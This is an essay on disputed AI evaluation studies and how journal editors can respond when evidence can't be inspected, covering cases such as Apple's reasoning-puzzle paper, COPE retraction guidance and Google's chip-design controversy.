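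Counting also doesn't obviously explain the results on number grids, a type of puzzle that Webb and colleagues had invented and considered their most important evidence against memorisation. When the missing number was always in the bottom-right corner, GPT-4 solved 81% of the grids and people solved 72%. When it could be anywhere, GPT-4 solved 48% and people solved 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols barely affected how well GPT-4 or people did, which supports Webb and colleagues.

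The original team's detailed data also showed that, on 18 story puzzles, GPT-4 chose correctly 16 times when the right answer came first and 11 times when it came second, a difference the averages had hidden. With so few stories, this could have been luck, but Lewis and Mitchell ran a new test and found that answer order had a strong effect on GPT-4 and none on people.

By this point the two sides agreed on most of the facts about the letter puzzles. The original scores were reproducible, and models did much worse with a shuffled alphabet while people did not. But they disagreed about whether a model that fails because it can't count has failed at analogy. Webb and colleagues argue that a test of one ability shouldn't depend on another, just as a test for young children shouldn't. Their critics think that a general ability to reason should survive a new alphabet. More data could show how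 much of the failure is due to counting, but not which idea of reasoning is better.

### Apple's unsolvable puzzles

Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) had a more basic error to answer for in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero, and the researchers took this as evidence of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning. They published the rules of each puzzle and the full prompts.

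In one of Apple's puzzles, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held three people in the larger versions, and Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that these have no solution with six or more pairs. Apple had marked the models as failing for not solving these impossible versions. Anyone can confirm from the rules that no solution exists by having a computer try every sequence of crossings, without access to the models or Apple's data.

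Apple's revised paper leaves out the puzzles with six or more pairs, explaining that "the puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size, which makes them less suitable for testing planning. This is an evasive way to describe impossible puzzles, and someone who read only the revised version might not realise there had been an error. But Shojaee and colleagues also make a sound argument that their conclusion of a collapse survives without these puzzles. The models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings.

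The reply "our conclusions are unchanged" is convincing when authors remove the disputed results and show what remains, as Apple did here. How much they need to show depends on the size of the error compared with the lead. Suppose one model beat another by 10 questions out of 500 and a critic finds 15 wrong answer keys. Correcting a key can take a mark from one model and give it to the other, so 15 corrections could change the gap by as many as 30 questions. The authors would need to recount in that case, but not if the lead was 100 questions.

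Lawsen also objected to the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* disks takes 2^*N* − 1 moves. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, more than the 64,000 that Apple allowed, so Apple dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and the solution for eight needs only about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, well before the models reached any limit.

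Lawsen suggests that models may stop early by choice, and quotes one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". The raw answers from Apple's tests would show how often this happened, since a list that breaks off is easy to tell from one with an illegal move.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with lightly adapted versions of Apple's prompts. They asked for a few Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Long answers are therefore unlikely to fully explain the failures, although results from a different model can't show exactly why the models Apple tested failed.

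On the river puzzle, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. A boat that size makes the puzzle easy, because one pair can ferry the other 99 across one pair at a time, in 197 crossings, without separating anyone from their agent. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. It had little difficulty with two or three pairs and a boat for two, the sizes at which the models Apple tested were already failing. That result matters more for Apple's claim. Apple may have measured those models correctly and still been wrong to generalise about "frontier" reasoning models.

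The biggest disagreement is over what counts as solving the puzzle. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports "very high accuracy". Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a model could carry out the steps itself, and that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. Both are reasonable to test, and a model can pass one test and fail the other.

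### Who the critic is

Lawsen's comment had weaknesses that made it easy to dismiss, but they don't affect its point about the river puzzle, which readers can check for themselves. The comment was a preprint written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, an early version contained mistakes about how many tokens the puzzles required, and the test with programs had too few trials for firm statistics. These are good reasons to be cautious about that test, because readers have to take its result largely on trust.

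A critic who works for a competitor should say so, and readers can reasonably be warier of any unpublished figures the critic offers. But the critic's employer has no bearing on whether an arithmetic error is real.

"Not peer reviewed" is an especially weak reply in machine learning, where the big conferences rarely offer a way to get a critique reviewed. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a flawed conference paper has the authority of peer review, which an informal critique lacks, so its authors can dismiss valid concerns until people lose interest. They also acknowledge that unverified accusations can harm researchers whose work is sound. In either case, it is better to check the objection than to argue about where it appeared.

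### "Newer models do better"

This reply is tempting because it is often true. In *Frontier Lag*, first posted in May 2026 and revised in September, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far published evaluations trail the best available models. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work, and found 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. A language model read the titles and abstracts and selected 18,574 that tested a named model on a practical task, such as diagnosing patients or writing code. Two people coded a sample by hand as a check.

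One study compared the strongest model each paper tested with the strongest one publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Across the 12,668 papers where this was possible, the median gap was 10.45 points, about a third larger than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap is growing by about four points a year.

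The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the researchers could examine gave a test date. For the rest, the researchers assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or when the model came out if that was later. Assuming 365 days lowers the median to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median was 3.52. Those papers are not a random sample, since medical papers give dates far more often than coding papers do, but the 10-point figure depends heavily on the assumed delay.

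Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw a conclusion about "AI" or language models in general instead of the models tested. "Newer models do better" is a relevant reply to such a conclusion. If a 2024 paper concludes that AI can't interpret heart traces and a 2026 model can, the conclusion is out of date. The authors should then correct the sentence to name the model they tested and when they tested it.

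Pointing to a newer model's success doesn't answer a critic who says the 2024 model's score was wrong. That score stays in the record, where it can mislead people about progress. If the paper reports 70% for a model that really scored 60%, a new model that scores 90% seems to have gained 20 points when it has gained 30. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge this when they write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They also found that the lag behind the frontier did not differ significantly between papers with negative conclusions and papers with positive ones, so it isn't a reason to discount the pessimistic papers more than the optimistic ones.

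The original question becomes harder to settle as the model ages. GPT-3 was no longer available when Lewis and Mitchell tested the number grids, so they could test only its successors.

### Partial releases

When authors reply that they have released some materials, readers should check whether the release covers the disputed point. Google's addendum to its breast-screening paper, for example, left out the predictions that outsiders needed to recheck the American scores.

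Apple released enough information for others to identify the impossible river puzzles, because this required only the puzzle rules. Comparing scores was harder because the paper showed most accuracy results only as charts, so Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had to estimate the figures by eye. Such estimates are accurate enough to show a collapse, but not to settle a disagreement over a few percentage points.

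Gringras and Salahshoor want authors to disclose more, but they offer their own full data for individual papers only on request. They did publish the instructions they gave the language model and a website that shows their findings for any one paper. A critic can look up a suspicious case on the website, but needs the full data to recompute the median.

### Silence and delay

Rick Trebino, a physicist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote a well-known account, *How to publish a scientific comment* (2009), of trying to correct a paper that he says claimed to prove his life's work wrong. He asked its authors for key parameters they had left out, got no answer, and worked them out from the graphs. According to a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, *How to Publish a Scientific Comment in 1 2 3 Easy Steps* (2009), the journal then allowed only one page, the reviewers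 wanted more detail, and the attempt failed. In a longer version, *How to Publish a Scientific Comment in 123 Easy Steps*, Trebino mentions some scientists' suspicion that editors avoid comments because they expose papers the journal should have rejected.

This is one physicist's one-sided account, written partly as humor, so it can't show how common such treatment is. Other critics also waited a long time. *Nature* took at least eight months to publish the critique of Google's breast-screening paper, and Nuijten's group spent nine months asking for data. These cases became well known or critics chose to write about them, so they may be slower than average.

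Delay is especially harmful in AI because providers retire models quickly. If a comment takes eight months to appear, the critic may no longer be able to test the model again to answer the authors' reply.

Many delays have innocent causes. The student who ran the evaluation may have left, and nobody else may know where the files are. A hospital's ethics board or a company's lawyers may have to approve a release. Referees are slow, and a journal that prints a comment and reply together has to wait for both. A proper answer may need a new experiment. Hodel and West first posted their critique in August 2023 and didn't get ethics approval for their own student experiment until November.

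The size of the request helps to distinguish a justified delay from stalling, since nobody needs months to state a model version. If the authors ask for more time, the critic can reasonably ask what they are waiting for and when they expect to have it. Authors who are working on a reply can usually answer both questions. The critique should still be published if they never reply, which is a good reason for journals to set a deadline for replies, as JMIR does.

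## What an editor can decide when the evidence cannot be inspected

After the critic and the authors have made their arguments, the editor must decide what, if anything, to attach to the paper. With a closed evaluation, the editor often knows no more than readers do, because referees seldom rerun a test and the journal may not have the questions or the raw answers on file. But the editor can ask to see the materials in confidence and publish a notice if the authors refuse.

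In 2025, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) published a third version of its retraction advice for editors and new, separate advice on expressions of concern. Journals don't have to follow either, but a critic can quote them to an editor who seems unsure what to do.

### From no action to retraction

The table lists an editor's seven main choices. COPE sets tests for corrections, expressions of concern and retractions. Kristin Inman of the American Physiological Society summarises these tests in *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, published in Science Editor. The other four rows describe ordinary practice.

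| Decision | When it fits | Example from a closed evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| No action | The complaint is mistaken or too vague to test | The critic's low score came from answers that the critic's own software cut off |
| Published exchange | Both sides have a reasonable case and nobody has shown an error | The critic got a lower score with different questions and an unknown prompt |
| Correction | A small error leaves the conclusions standing, with no sign of misconduct | The authors misprinted one of ten scores |
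| Addendum | The authors supply something the paper left out | The model version and the dates of the runs |
| Editor's note | The journal is looking into a concern and expects to finish soon | The authors have promised the raw answers within three weeks |
| Expression of concern | The doubts are substantial and credible, but the editor lacks the information to choose between a correction and a retraction | A score is arithmetically impossible and the authors can't find the raw answers |
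| Retraction | There is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, or of misconduct | The raw answers show that a different model took the test |

An editor should choose among these options by what the evidence shows about the result, regardless of how helpful the authors have been. COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) state that the purpose of a retraction is to correct the literature, not to punish the authors, and that an honest mistake can be reason enough for one.

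An editor can decide to take no action, but only after investigating. COPE records that members discussing one anonymised case at its Forum thought a journal has to investigate a potential problem once it knows of one, even if the person who raised it has withdrawn the complaint.

Whether an error is small depends on the claim it affects. Suppose a paper's main finding is that a model beat doctors by 91% to 88%, but the model actually scored 87%. The error is only four points, but the finding no longer holds, so a correction is the wrong notice. The same error would hardly matter if the main finding were that the model had improved on a predecessor's 40%.

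The choice between an editor's note and an expression of concern depends mostly on time. COPE recommends an expression of concern when resolving a credible doubt will take "some time (eg several months)", according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. Editors are often reluctant to use one. When COPE invited comments on the subject in 2018, one person wrote that people see an expression of concern as a "mini-retraction", and proposed quickly posting an editor's note instead, then a second note with the outcome. *Nature* used an editor's note, and later an addendum, in the dispute over Google's chip-design paper.

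### COPE's provisions for missing information

Three parts of COPE's advice apply when an editor can't get the evidence. First, COPE warns that retraction may not be appropriate when the editor is uncertain because of insufficient information, delays or an inability to obtain information, and suggests considering an expression of concern. Second, Inman's summary of the grounds for an expression of concern includes two that apply here: a request to the authors for additional information that is "not immediately available", and a breach of journal policy that nobody can resolve, for example because data that were available at publication no longer are. Third, uncooperative authors should not delay a retraction.

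The first and third provisions apply at different stages, so they don't conflict. If a critic uses public questions to show that wrong answer keys produced the winning model's lead, the editor already has grounds to retract and needn't wait for the authors. The authors' silence does not count as evidence when the critic has only a suspicion. Retraction Watch reports the same rule for universities, that an editor who is convinced a paper is seriously flawed should not delay the notice until an institutional investigation ends.

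"Not immediately available" can describe files that a student took when they left or files that a company never intends to send. The phrase fits the first case better, but the editor may not know for months which case applies, and a notice helps readers in either case.

The provision on lost data fits a paper whose link to a file of model answers no longer works. It doesn't obviously fit a paper whose authors never released the answers and whose journal never required them to, because then there is no breach. It also doesn't clearly fit a paper that tested a model its provider has since retired, unless the authors had committed to keeping a copy. In either of these cases, the editor would have to rely on the more general ground that the doubts are substantial and credible.

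COPE's Forum has discussed a case in which editors noticed discrepancies in published spectra, the charts that chemists use to identify substances, and the original files were gone. Without those files, the authors' institute found no evidence of deliberate manipulation and recommended letting the papers stand. The journal was considering whether to accept this or to publish an expression of concern describing the discrepancies, the institute's inquiry and the missing files. Publishing the expression of concern seems clearly better, because readers need to know whether they can rely on the spectra. The institute's finding about manipulation doesn't settle that, and the missing files give no reassurance.

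In the other case, a paper's analysis was in doubt and its data no longer existed. One option was to let the authors publish a note saying that the errors were minor and did not alter the findings, with confirmation from a disinterested third party chosen by the editors. It is hard to see how anyone could confirm this without the data. The option works much better for a closed AI evaluation, because the data usually still exist and the authors don't want to publish them.

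### Who should have to prove what

Retraction normally requires evidence that a finding is unreliable, and when an evaluation is closed, its authors may be the only people who have that evidence. If two teams' grading software contains the same bug but only one team publishes its raw answers, an outsider can find the bug in that team's work and the journal can retract the paper, while the other team's paper remains unretracted. A rule that leaves the whole burden of proof on the critic therefore gives authors a reason to disclose less.

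An editor could instead require authors to prove their result once someone has raised a credible doubt. The authors have the evidence, can usually produce it with less work than a critic would need to rebuild the test, and chose to seek scientific credit. In COPE's 2018 discussion, *Expressions of Concern*, one participant would retract a paper if there was evidence against it and no institution was going to investigate, leaving the author to seek clearance. Medical editors already shift the burden of proof in one situation. Under *Scientific Misconduct*, the guidance of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), if someone has published a fraudulent paper, an editor can't assume that their earlier work is valid. The editor may ask the author's institution to vouch for that work, or may retract it. But this rule applies only after fraud has been proven, so it is weak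 support for shifting the burden to authors who haven't been shown to have done anything wrong.

There are good arguments against making retraction the general rule when evidence can't be inspected. Some authors can't produce the evidence because of a licence, an ethics board or a lost disk, and their results may be correct. A competitor could get a sound paper retracted by demanding evidence that its authors aren't free to share. Readers also tend to take a retraction as a finding that the result was false, when the editor may have found only that nobody could check it. Gabelica and colleagues found that requests for data very often go unanswered, even when authors have promised to share it. Authors are probably more likely to answer an editor than a stranger, but a journal that retracted every paper whose authors didn't answer would still lose a great deal of sound research.

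The more good reasons for secrecy an editor accommodates, the more suspicious a refusal to share evidence becomes. In a hypothetical example, there are credible doubts about 100 papers, ten of which are seriously wrong. The editor asks every team to publish its test questions. Nine of the ten teams with faulty papers refuse, but so do 45 of the other 90, because they want to use the questions again. Only nine of the 54 refusals, or one in six, come from teams with faulty papers. If the editor instead asks each team to show the questions only to one expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement, nine of the ten teams with faulty papers still refuse, but only nine of the other 90 do. Half of the refusals now come from teams with faulty papers.

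Even a one-in-two chance is not clear evidence that a particular paper is wrong, but it is ample reason for an expression of concern. A sensible process would therefore require the critic to raise a specific and credible doubt first. The authors would then have to let someone the editor trusts inspect the relevant materials, but would not have to prove their conclusion right. If they refused, the editor would tell readers so, and would retract the paper only if there were some further ground.

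An editor can also act if the authors broke the journal's rules. Authors agree to share their data when they submit to a journal that requires it or promise the data in the paper itself. If they then refuse, the journal can set a deadline, warn readers if the authors miss it and, in a serious case, retract the paper. COPE also lists "serious concerns about accountability for the research" as a reason for retraction, which could apply to authors who won't show even the editor how they got a result.

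The case is different when a paper's editors waived the rule, because its authors told the journal what they would withhold and the journal agreed. Retracting the paper later for that secrecy would be unfair, unless the authors misled the editors about the reasons. The journal still owes readers an explanation, and the waiver doesn't protect the authors if someone finds evidence of an error. Preferably, another editor should handle such a complaint, because the editor who granted the waiver has a decision to defend. COPE leaves the final decision on a retraction with the editor, except when the editor has a conflict of interest.

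### AlphaFold 3: a waived requirement

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. *Nature* published the paper on 8 May 2024 without the code, which the journal normally requires. The companies supplied pseudocode, which outlines the program's steps but can't be run, and a website where outsiders could request a few predictions a day for a limited range of molecules. Roland Dunbrack, one of the referees, said he had asked for the code repeatedly and never got it. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest.

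*Nature* defended the exception in an editorial that month. It argued that companies pay for much of the world's research and that journals should encourage them to publish it, and it also mentioned biosecurity. DeepMind promised within days to release the program within six months. It did so on 11 November, though academics have to apply for the trained model and can't use it commercially. *Nature* recorded the change in an addendum.

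The companies had withheld the code and the trained model, but many of the protein structures behind the accuracy figures were public. By the autumn, other groups had used the published description to build similar models. This was good evidence that the method worked, though not that every figure in the paper was exact. Nobody had shown that any figure was wrong, so there were no grounds for a retraction or an expression of concern, and the authors had broken no agreement with the journal.

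The addendum was therefore the right notice, but it came six months too late for anyone who wanted to check the work in May. The paper did state that its authors were not providing the code. *Nature* could have published a short note alongside it, explaining why the editors had made an exception and what the referees had been able to examine. Readers instead learned this from an editorial and a referee who spoke to the press.

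### A retraction after the author refused the editors

In April 2026, *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*, a journal of the American Psychological Association, published a paper on how using generative AI affects people's confidence in their work. The study covered 1,923 adults in the United States and Canada who signed up online and did work-like tasks using AI. The association promoted the paper in a press release, and *Time* covered it. Critics soon questioned the study's design, its analysis and whether it had ethics approval, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI*.

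A journal retracted a paper on the cognitive impact of generative AI about five months after publishing it, Retraction Watch reported in September (*CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI*, 2026). The retraction came after the paper's sole author, the chief executive of an AI company, refused to share the data with the editors. This was quicker than *Nature*, which took longer just to publish the critique of Google's breast-screening paper.

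On a strict reading of COPE's advice, an editor who can't obtain the data is uncertain and should consider an expression of concern before a retraction. But this author refused to give the data to the editors, who can read a survey file in confidence, so the usual worries about privacy and competitors are much weaker. The paper also had no co-author who could vouch for the data. COPE's accountability ground for retraction fits these facts well. So does the association's ethics code, under which members should not withhold data from competent colleagues who want to verify a published result, with exceptions for confidentiality and legally protected proprietary data.

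The retraction seems justified, but the refusal doesn't show that the survey's conclusions were false, only that the one person who could have supported them declined to. Another retraction in 2026 involved an analysis that had combined 51 existing studies of ChatGPT and learning. In the notice, quoted by Futurism, the editor referred to lost confidence in "the validity of the analysis and resulting conclusions". That editor also didn't declare the conclusion false. But anyone who doubted the decision could go back to the 51 studies, which isn't possible with the survey.

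### MIT's verdict without its reasons

An institution can sometimes inspect evidence that an editor can't. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a paper reporting that an AI tool had helped materials scientists at a large, unnamed company's laboratory discover 44% more materials. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists, praised the paper publicly. After a computer scientist raised doubts about it in January 2025, Acemoglu and Autor took the matter to the university, which reviewed it confidentially.

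On 16 May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked a preprint server to remove the paper, and asked the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, to which Toner-Rodgers had submitted it, to withdraw it from consideration. The server withdrew the paper within days, about six months after it appeared and four months after the first doubts. MIT did not publish the review or explain its findings, citing student-privacy law and its own policies.

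Readers have good reason to accept MIT's verdict on the paper, even though they haven't seen the evidence. MIT could question its own student and ask for records that no outsider could demand, and it gained nothing by disavowing a celebrated paper. Acemoglu and Autor, who had praised the work, joined in disavowing it. But outsiders can't tell from the announcement what was wrong with the data or how MIT found out, so they can't learn from the case what to look for in the next paper about an unnamed company.

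US law limits what a university may tell a journal about a misconduct investigation, as The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026) explains, and the university may also tell the journal what it can print. COPE encourages journals to publish whatever information they lawfully can. An editor who acts on a private finding should name the institution, give the date and state whether the journal has seen the report. Otherwise, readers may assume the editor examined the data independently.

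### An expression of concern that the authors prompted

Much more of the evidence was public when *Science* flagged a well-known study of chatbots in June 2026. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported on 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo reduced their belief by about 20%, and the effect persisted two months later. The authors had put their data online, and outsiders took an interest. Dollman (2025), for example, set out to replicate the results in *Debunkbot Analysis*.

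The authors eventually learned that the public data did not reproduce some of the paper's figures. They then found two faults, which Phelan describes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The analysis code had not followed the paper's stated rules for excluding participants, and an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. The authors gave *Science* a corrected analysis, which they said matched the original in direction, statistical significance and size of effect.

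The researchers told *Science* in May about a problem with their paper's figures, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, so the journal warned readers within about a month. By then the paper had been out for almost 21 months. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. This supports the claim that chatbots can weaken belief in conspiracy theories, but it can't show which of the original paper's figures were wrong. Nyhan thinks journals should rerun every analysis from the authors' data and code before accepting a paper, which would probably have caught the problem.

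In September, the authors added corrected files to the study's public archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The sample after screening is now 2,094 people, 96 fewer than in the original abstract, and 2,044 of them gave complete answers before and after the conversation. The effect is still about 20%. A linked archive holds the code and survey files needed to repeat the whole analysis, with participants' identifying details removed. So anyone can check the authors' claim that their findings hold up, without waiting for *Science* to finish its evaluation. The archive also refers to replacement supplementary materials and a list of corrections, which suggests that the authors expect a formal correction rather than a retraction.

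Under COPE's tests, *Science* chose the right notice, since it knew of a real fault but had not finished judging the consequences. Yet many people regard that notice as a mild retraction, and it went to authors who had shared their data, reported their own error and supplied a repair. The AlphaFold 3 paper, whose code was withheld for six months, received an addendum. The two notices deal with different problems, but a researcher deciding how much to disclose could easily conclude, wrongly, that disclosing more leads to a harsher notice. Editors can reduce this risk by saying prominently that the authors reported the error themselves.

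### What to write in the notice

Nancy Chescheir, who chairs COPE, told Retraction Watch that some retraction notices contain little more than the fact that the paper has been retracted. COPE wants journals to explain the problem, refer to any relevant outside investigation and make the notice free to read. With permission, they can also name the critic. For an expression of concern, Science Editor's *Expressing Concern and Other Corrections in the Scientific Literature* recommends giving the grounds, naming any investigating body and promising to report the outcome.

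When the evidence is private, readers also need to know who examined what, and what nobody outside the authors' team has seen. The *Science* notice does this fairly well. It describes the faults, lists what the authors supplied and attributes to them the claim that the results still hold, so readers can see that the journal has not yet confirmed it. It doesn't give the number of extra rows or identify the affected figures, and even a rough number would have helped people who had cited the paper.

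For the hypothetical paper that reports 86% on 500 hidden questions, an editor could write:

"A critic has questioned the reported score of 86%. On 3 March, we asked the authors to let an independent expert inspect the questions, answer key and raw answers. They declined, citing a licence, but supplied the mark for every question. A statistician we chose confirmed that the marks add up to 86%. Nobody outside the company has checked whether the marks are right. We will update this notice by 1 September."

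The fourth sentence is fair to the authors because it rules out an arithmetic error. The fifth stops them from presenting that check as a full verification. If the notice left out the licence, readers might assume the authors had no reason to refuse. Readers also need the date of the request to tell a slow reply from a final one.

COPE allows an expression of concern to remain permanently when nobody can resolve the doubt. If that happens here, the editor should publish the promised update in September anyway, adding a dated line to say that the authors still decline to show the questions and that the journal has stopped investigating. Otherwise, someone who finds the paper three years later will reasonably suppose that an inquiry is still under way.

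## The dispute over Google's chip-design paper, 2021 to 2026

In June 2021, *Nature* published a paper in which Google researchers reported that an AI system could lay out parts of a computer chip in under six hours, at least as well as engineers who took months. Critics inside and outside Google have disputed the result ever since. Outsiders have never seen the chip designs Google used to test the system, but they have had much of the code since 2022 and a trained model since 2024. The dispute is therefore a good test of how much critics can establish without the original designs.

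### How the method places the parts of a chip

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks. A block can contain a few hundred *macros*, large components such as memory, and millions of *standard cells*, tiny logic gates. A file called a netlist records which components connect to which. *Macro placement* means choosing positions for the macros so that they don't overlap and everything else fits around them. Bad positions lead to long wires, which slow signals and use more power, or to congestion, where too many wires need the same space.

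Computers have helped lay out chips since the 1960s. *Simulated annealing*, the dominant method in the 1980s and early 1990s, starts from any layout and makes many small random changes. It keeps the changes that help and, especially early on, some that don't, so that it doesn't get stuck on a layout that no small change would improve. RePlAce, a newer academic program from the University of California, San Diego, treats components as electric charges that push each other apart. Companies such as Cadence and Synopsys sell commercial tools.

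In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Their program places the macros on a grid one at a time, largest first. A simpler method then spreads clusters of standard cells around them, and the program receives its reward only after this step.

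The best reward would be a commercial tool's full analysis of the layout, but that can take up to 72 hours, and the program needs tens of thousands of attempts. Mirhoseini and colleagues therefore used a *proxy cost*, a quick estimate of how bad a layout is:

proxy cost = wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density

The weights λ and γ determine how much congestion and crowding count. The wirelength of each connection is roughly half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around the components it joins, so a connection that spans 30 by 20 micrometres counts as 50. The proxy cost doesn't include timing, meaning whether signals arrive when they should.

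The program can also train on other blocks first, which is called *pre-training*. For the main results, it trained for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's TPUs, the company's own AI chips, then spent up to six hours adjusting to each test block. The paper's figure of "under six hours" covers only the second stage. Under the paper's assumption that one graphics processor equals ten ordinary ones, pre-training took 19,200 processor-hours and each test block took up to 1,920. For a company laying out hundreds of blocks, pre-training would add little time per block, but divided among the five test blocks it adds 3,840 processor-hours to each, twice the maximum for the second stage.

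### What the 2021 paper reported

In the main comparison, Mirhoseini and colleagues compared their layouts of five TPU blocks with RePlAce's and with those that Google's engineers had made for the previous generation of the chip. The slowest signal was less late than in the engineers' layout on all five blocks. Total wirelength was 2% to 6% shorter on three blocks and very slightly longer on two. Power use was lower on three blocks and about 2% higher on two. The sum of all the timing delays was worse on three of the five. The paper's phrase "superior or comparable" fairly describes most of these results, but five blocks is a small sample.

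RePlAce's layouts used less wire than those from Google's method on three of the five blocks, but Mirhoseini and colleagues judged its layouts for three of the five unusable because of late signals or congestion. They compared their method with simulated annealing only on the proxy measures, where annealing's layouts had 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion.

The paper cites confidentiality and says only that each of the five blocks has up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells. The one public design in the paper, an open-source processor called Ariane, appears in the learning curves but not in the main comparison. The authors offered the code "upon reasonable request".

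One of the referees was Andrew Kahng of San Diego, a leading expert on placement and one of the creators of RePlAce. He also wrote *Nature*'s accompanying commentary, in which he said the results "can indeed seem magical" to people in his field, according to a news report in *Communications of the ACM* (2023).

### The dispute inside Google

Satrajit Chatterjee, an engineer at Google, and several colleagues wrote a draft called *Stronger Baselines*. They argued that the 2021 paper had compared its method with a weak version of simulated annealing. Their version could make more kinds of changes and started from a better layout, and they reported that it beat reinforcement learning on 17 public circuits. Google refused to let them publish the draft and fired Chatterjee in March 2022. He sued for wrongful termination under California's whistleblower law.

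Chatterjee's amended complaint of February 2023 alleged that flaws in the method had biased the comparison and that a fair comparison gave "decidedly mixed" results. It also alleged fraud. In July 2023, a judge let the case proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, who co-wrote the chip-design paper, give a different account in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They quote two declarations that Google employees made for the lawsuit. In one, an investigator recalled Chatterjee saying that he suspected fraud but "did not have evidence to support his suspicion". In the other, an employee said an internal committee had found that the draft's experiments did not support its conclusions. Goldie and colleagues add that they gave the committee short scripts with which their method scored much better than it had in the draft and beat the draft's version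 of annealing.

Someone leaked a copy of the draft that lists no authors, so outsiders can read its argument. But they know the committee's reasoning only from the declarations and from the researchers whose paper the draft criticised. They can't tell whether Chatterjee's group ran the method badly or the scripts gave it some advantage.

### The San Diego group rebuilds the method

Google released code for the method in January 2022 under the name Circuit Training. The paper's statement about the code now pointed to this release. Kahng, Chung-Kuan Cheng and three colleagues then tried to test the method on publicly available designs.

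*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) complained that missing data and code had hampered evaluation of Google's method. Google had supplied two important parts, the proxy-cost calculation and the program that places the standard cells, only as binaries, which run but can't easily be read. The researchers worked out what both did and rewrote them. They also had to write their own simulated annealing code because the release had none. When Kahng presented the study in March 2023, he reported that human experts and simulated annealing had beaten Google's method in most cases.

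The group had also found a step that the 2021 paper left out. Before the program started, Google's software clustered the standard cells using a rough layout from a commercial tool. When the group replaced that layout with one that put every component at the same point, the final layout needed up to 10% more wire. If this was right, part of the method's success came from the kind of tool it was supposed to surpass.

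Goldie and Mirhoseini, who had left Google by then, objected that the group had not run their method as published. Igor Markov, another critic, wrote that Google's engineers had reviewed the study and raised no objections. Goldie and colleagues replied that the engineers had confirmed only one simple training run, and had warned the group in meetings and in writing that it was using too little computing power.

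### *Nature*'s investigation

On 20 September 2023, *Nature* added an editor's note to the paper, telling readers that "the performance claims in this article have been called into question" and that the editors were investigating. The next day, the journal retracted Kahng's commentary because he had changed his assessment since writing it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary*. Google told Retraction Watch that it stood by the paper.

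The investigation took about seven months and ended in the authors' favor. Goldie and colleagues quote an April 2024 letter in which Karl Ziemelis, *Nature*'s chief physical sciences editor, proposed an addendum instead of a correction because "there is little that actually needs correcting". The journal published the addendum in September 2024 and removed the editor's note without explaining what the investigation had found. At about the same time, Google released a pre-trained model and began calling the method AlphaChip.

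The addendum described the step with the rough layout and reported a test without it. Leaving the step out made almost no difference on one further TPU block, where the wirelength was 5,133 without it and 5,176 with it. A reader who commented on Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* objected that the block had at most a quarter of the wire of those in the original paper, and that its components were so thinly spread that almost any layout might have worked.

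The doubt was reasonable, but later evidence favors the 2021 paper on this point. In 2025, the San Diego group repeated its test on a newer version of the code with longer training, and the effect disappeared. The layouts that didn't use the commercial tool's positions needed 3% to 7% less wire. The paper should still have mentioned the step, but the step no longer looks like the reason for the method's results.

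### Markov's critique and the authors' answer

Markov, a placement expert and former professor at the University of Michigan, had posted a long critique as a preprint in June 2023. The first version of *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) said that errors had substantially undermined the Google paper's integrity. A revised version appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in late 2024, about half a year after *Nature* had finished its investigation.

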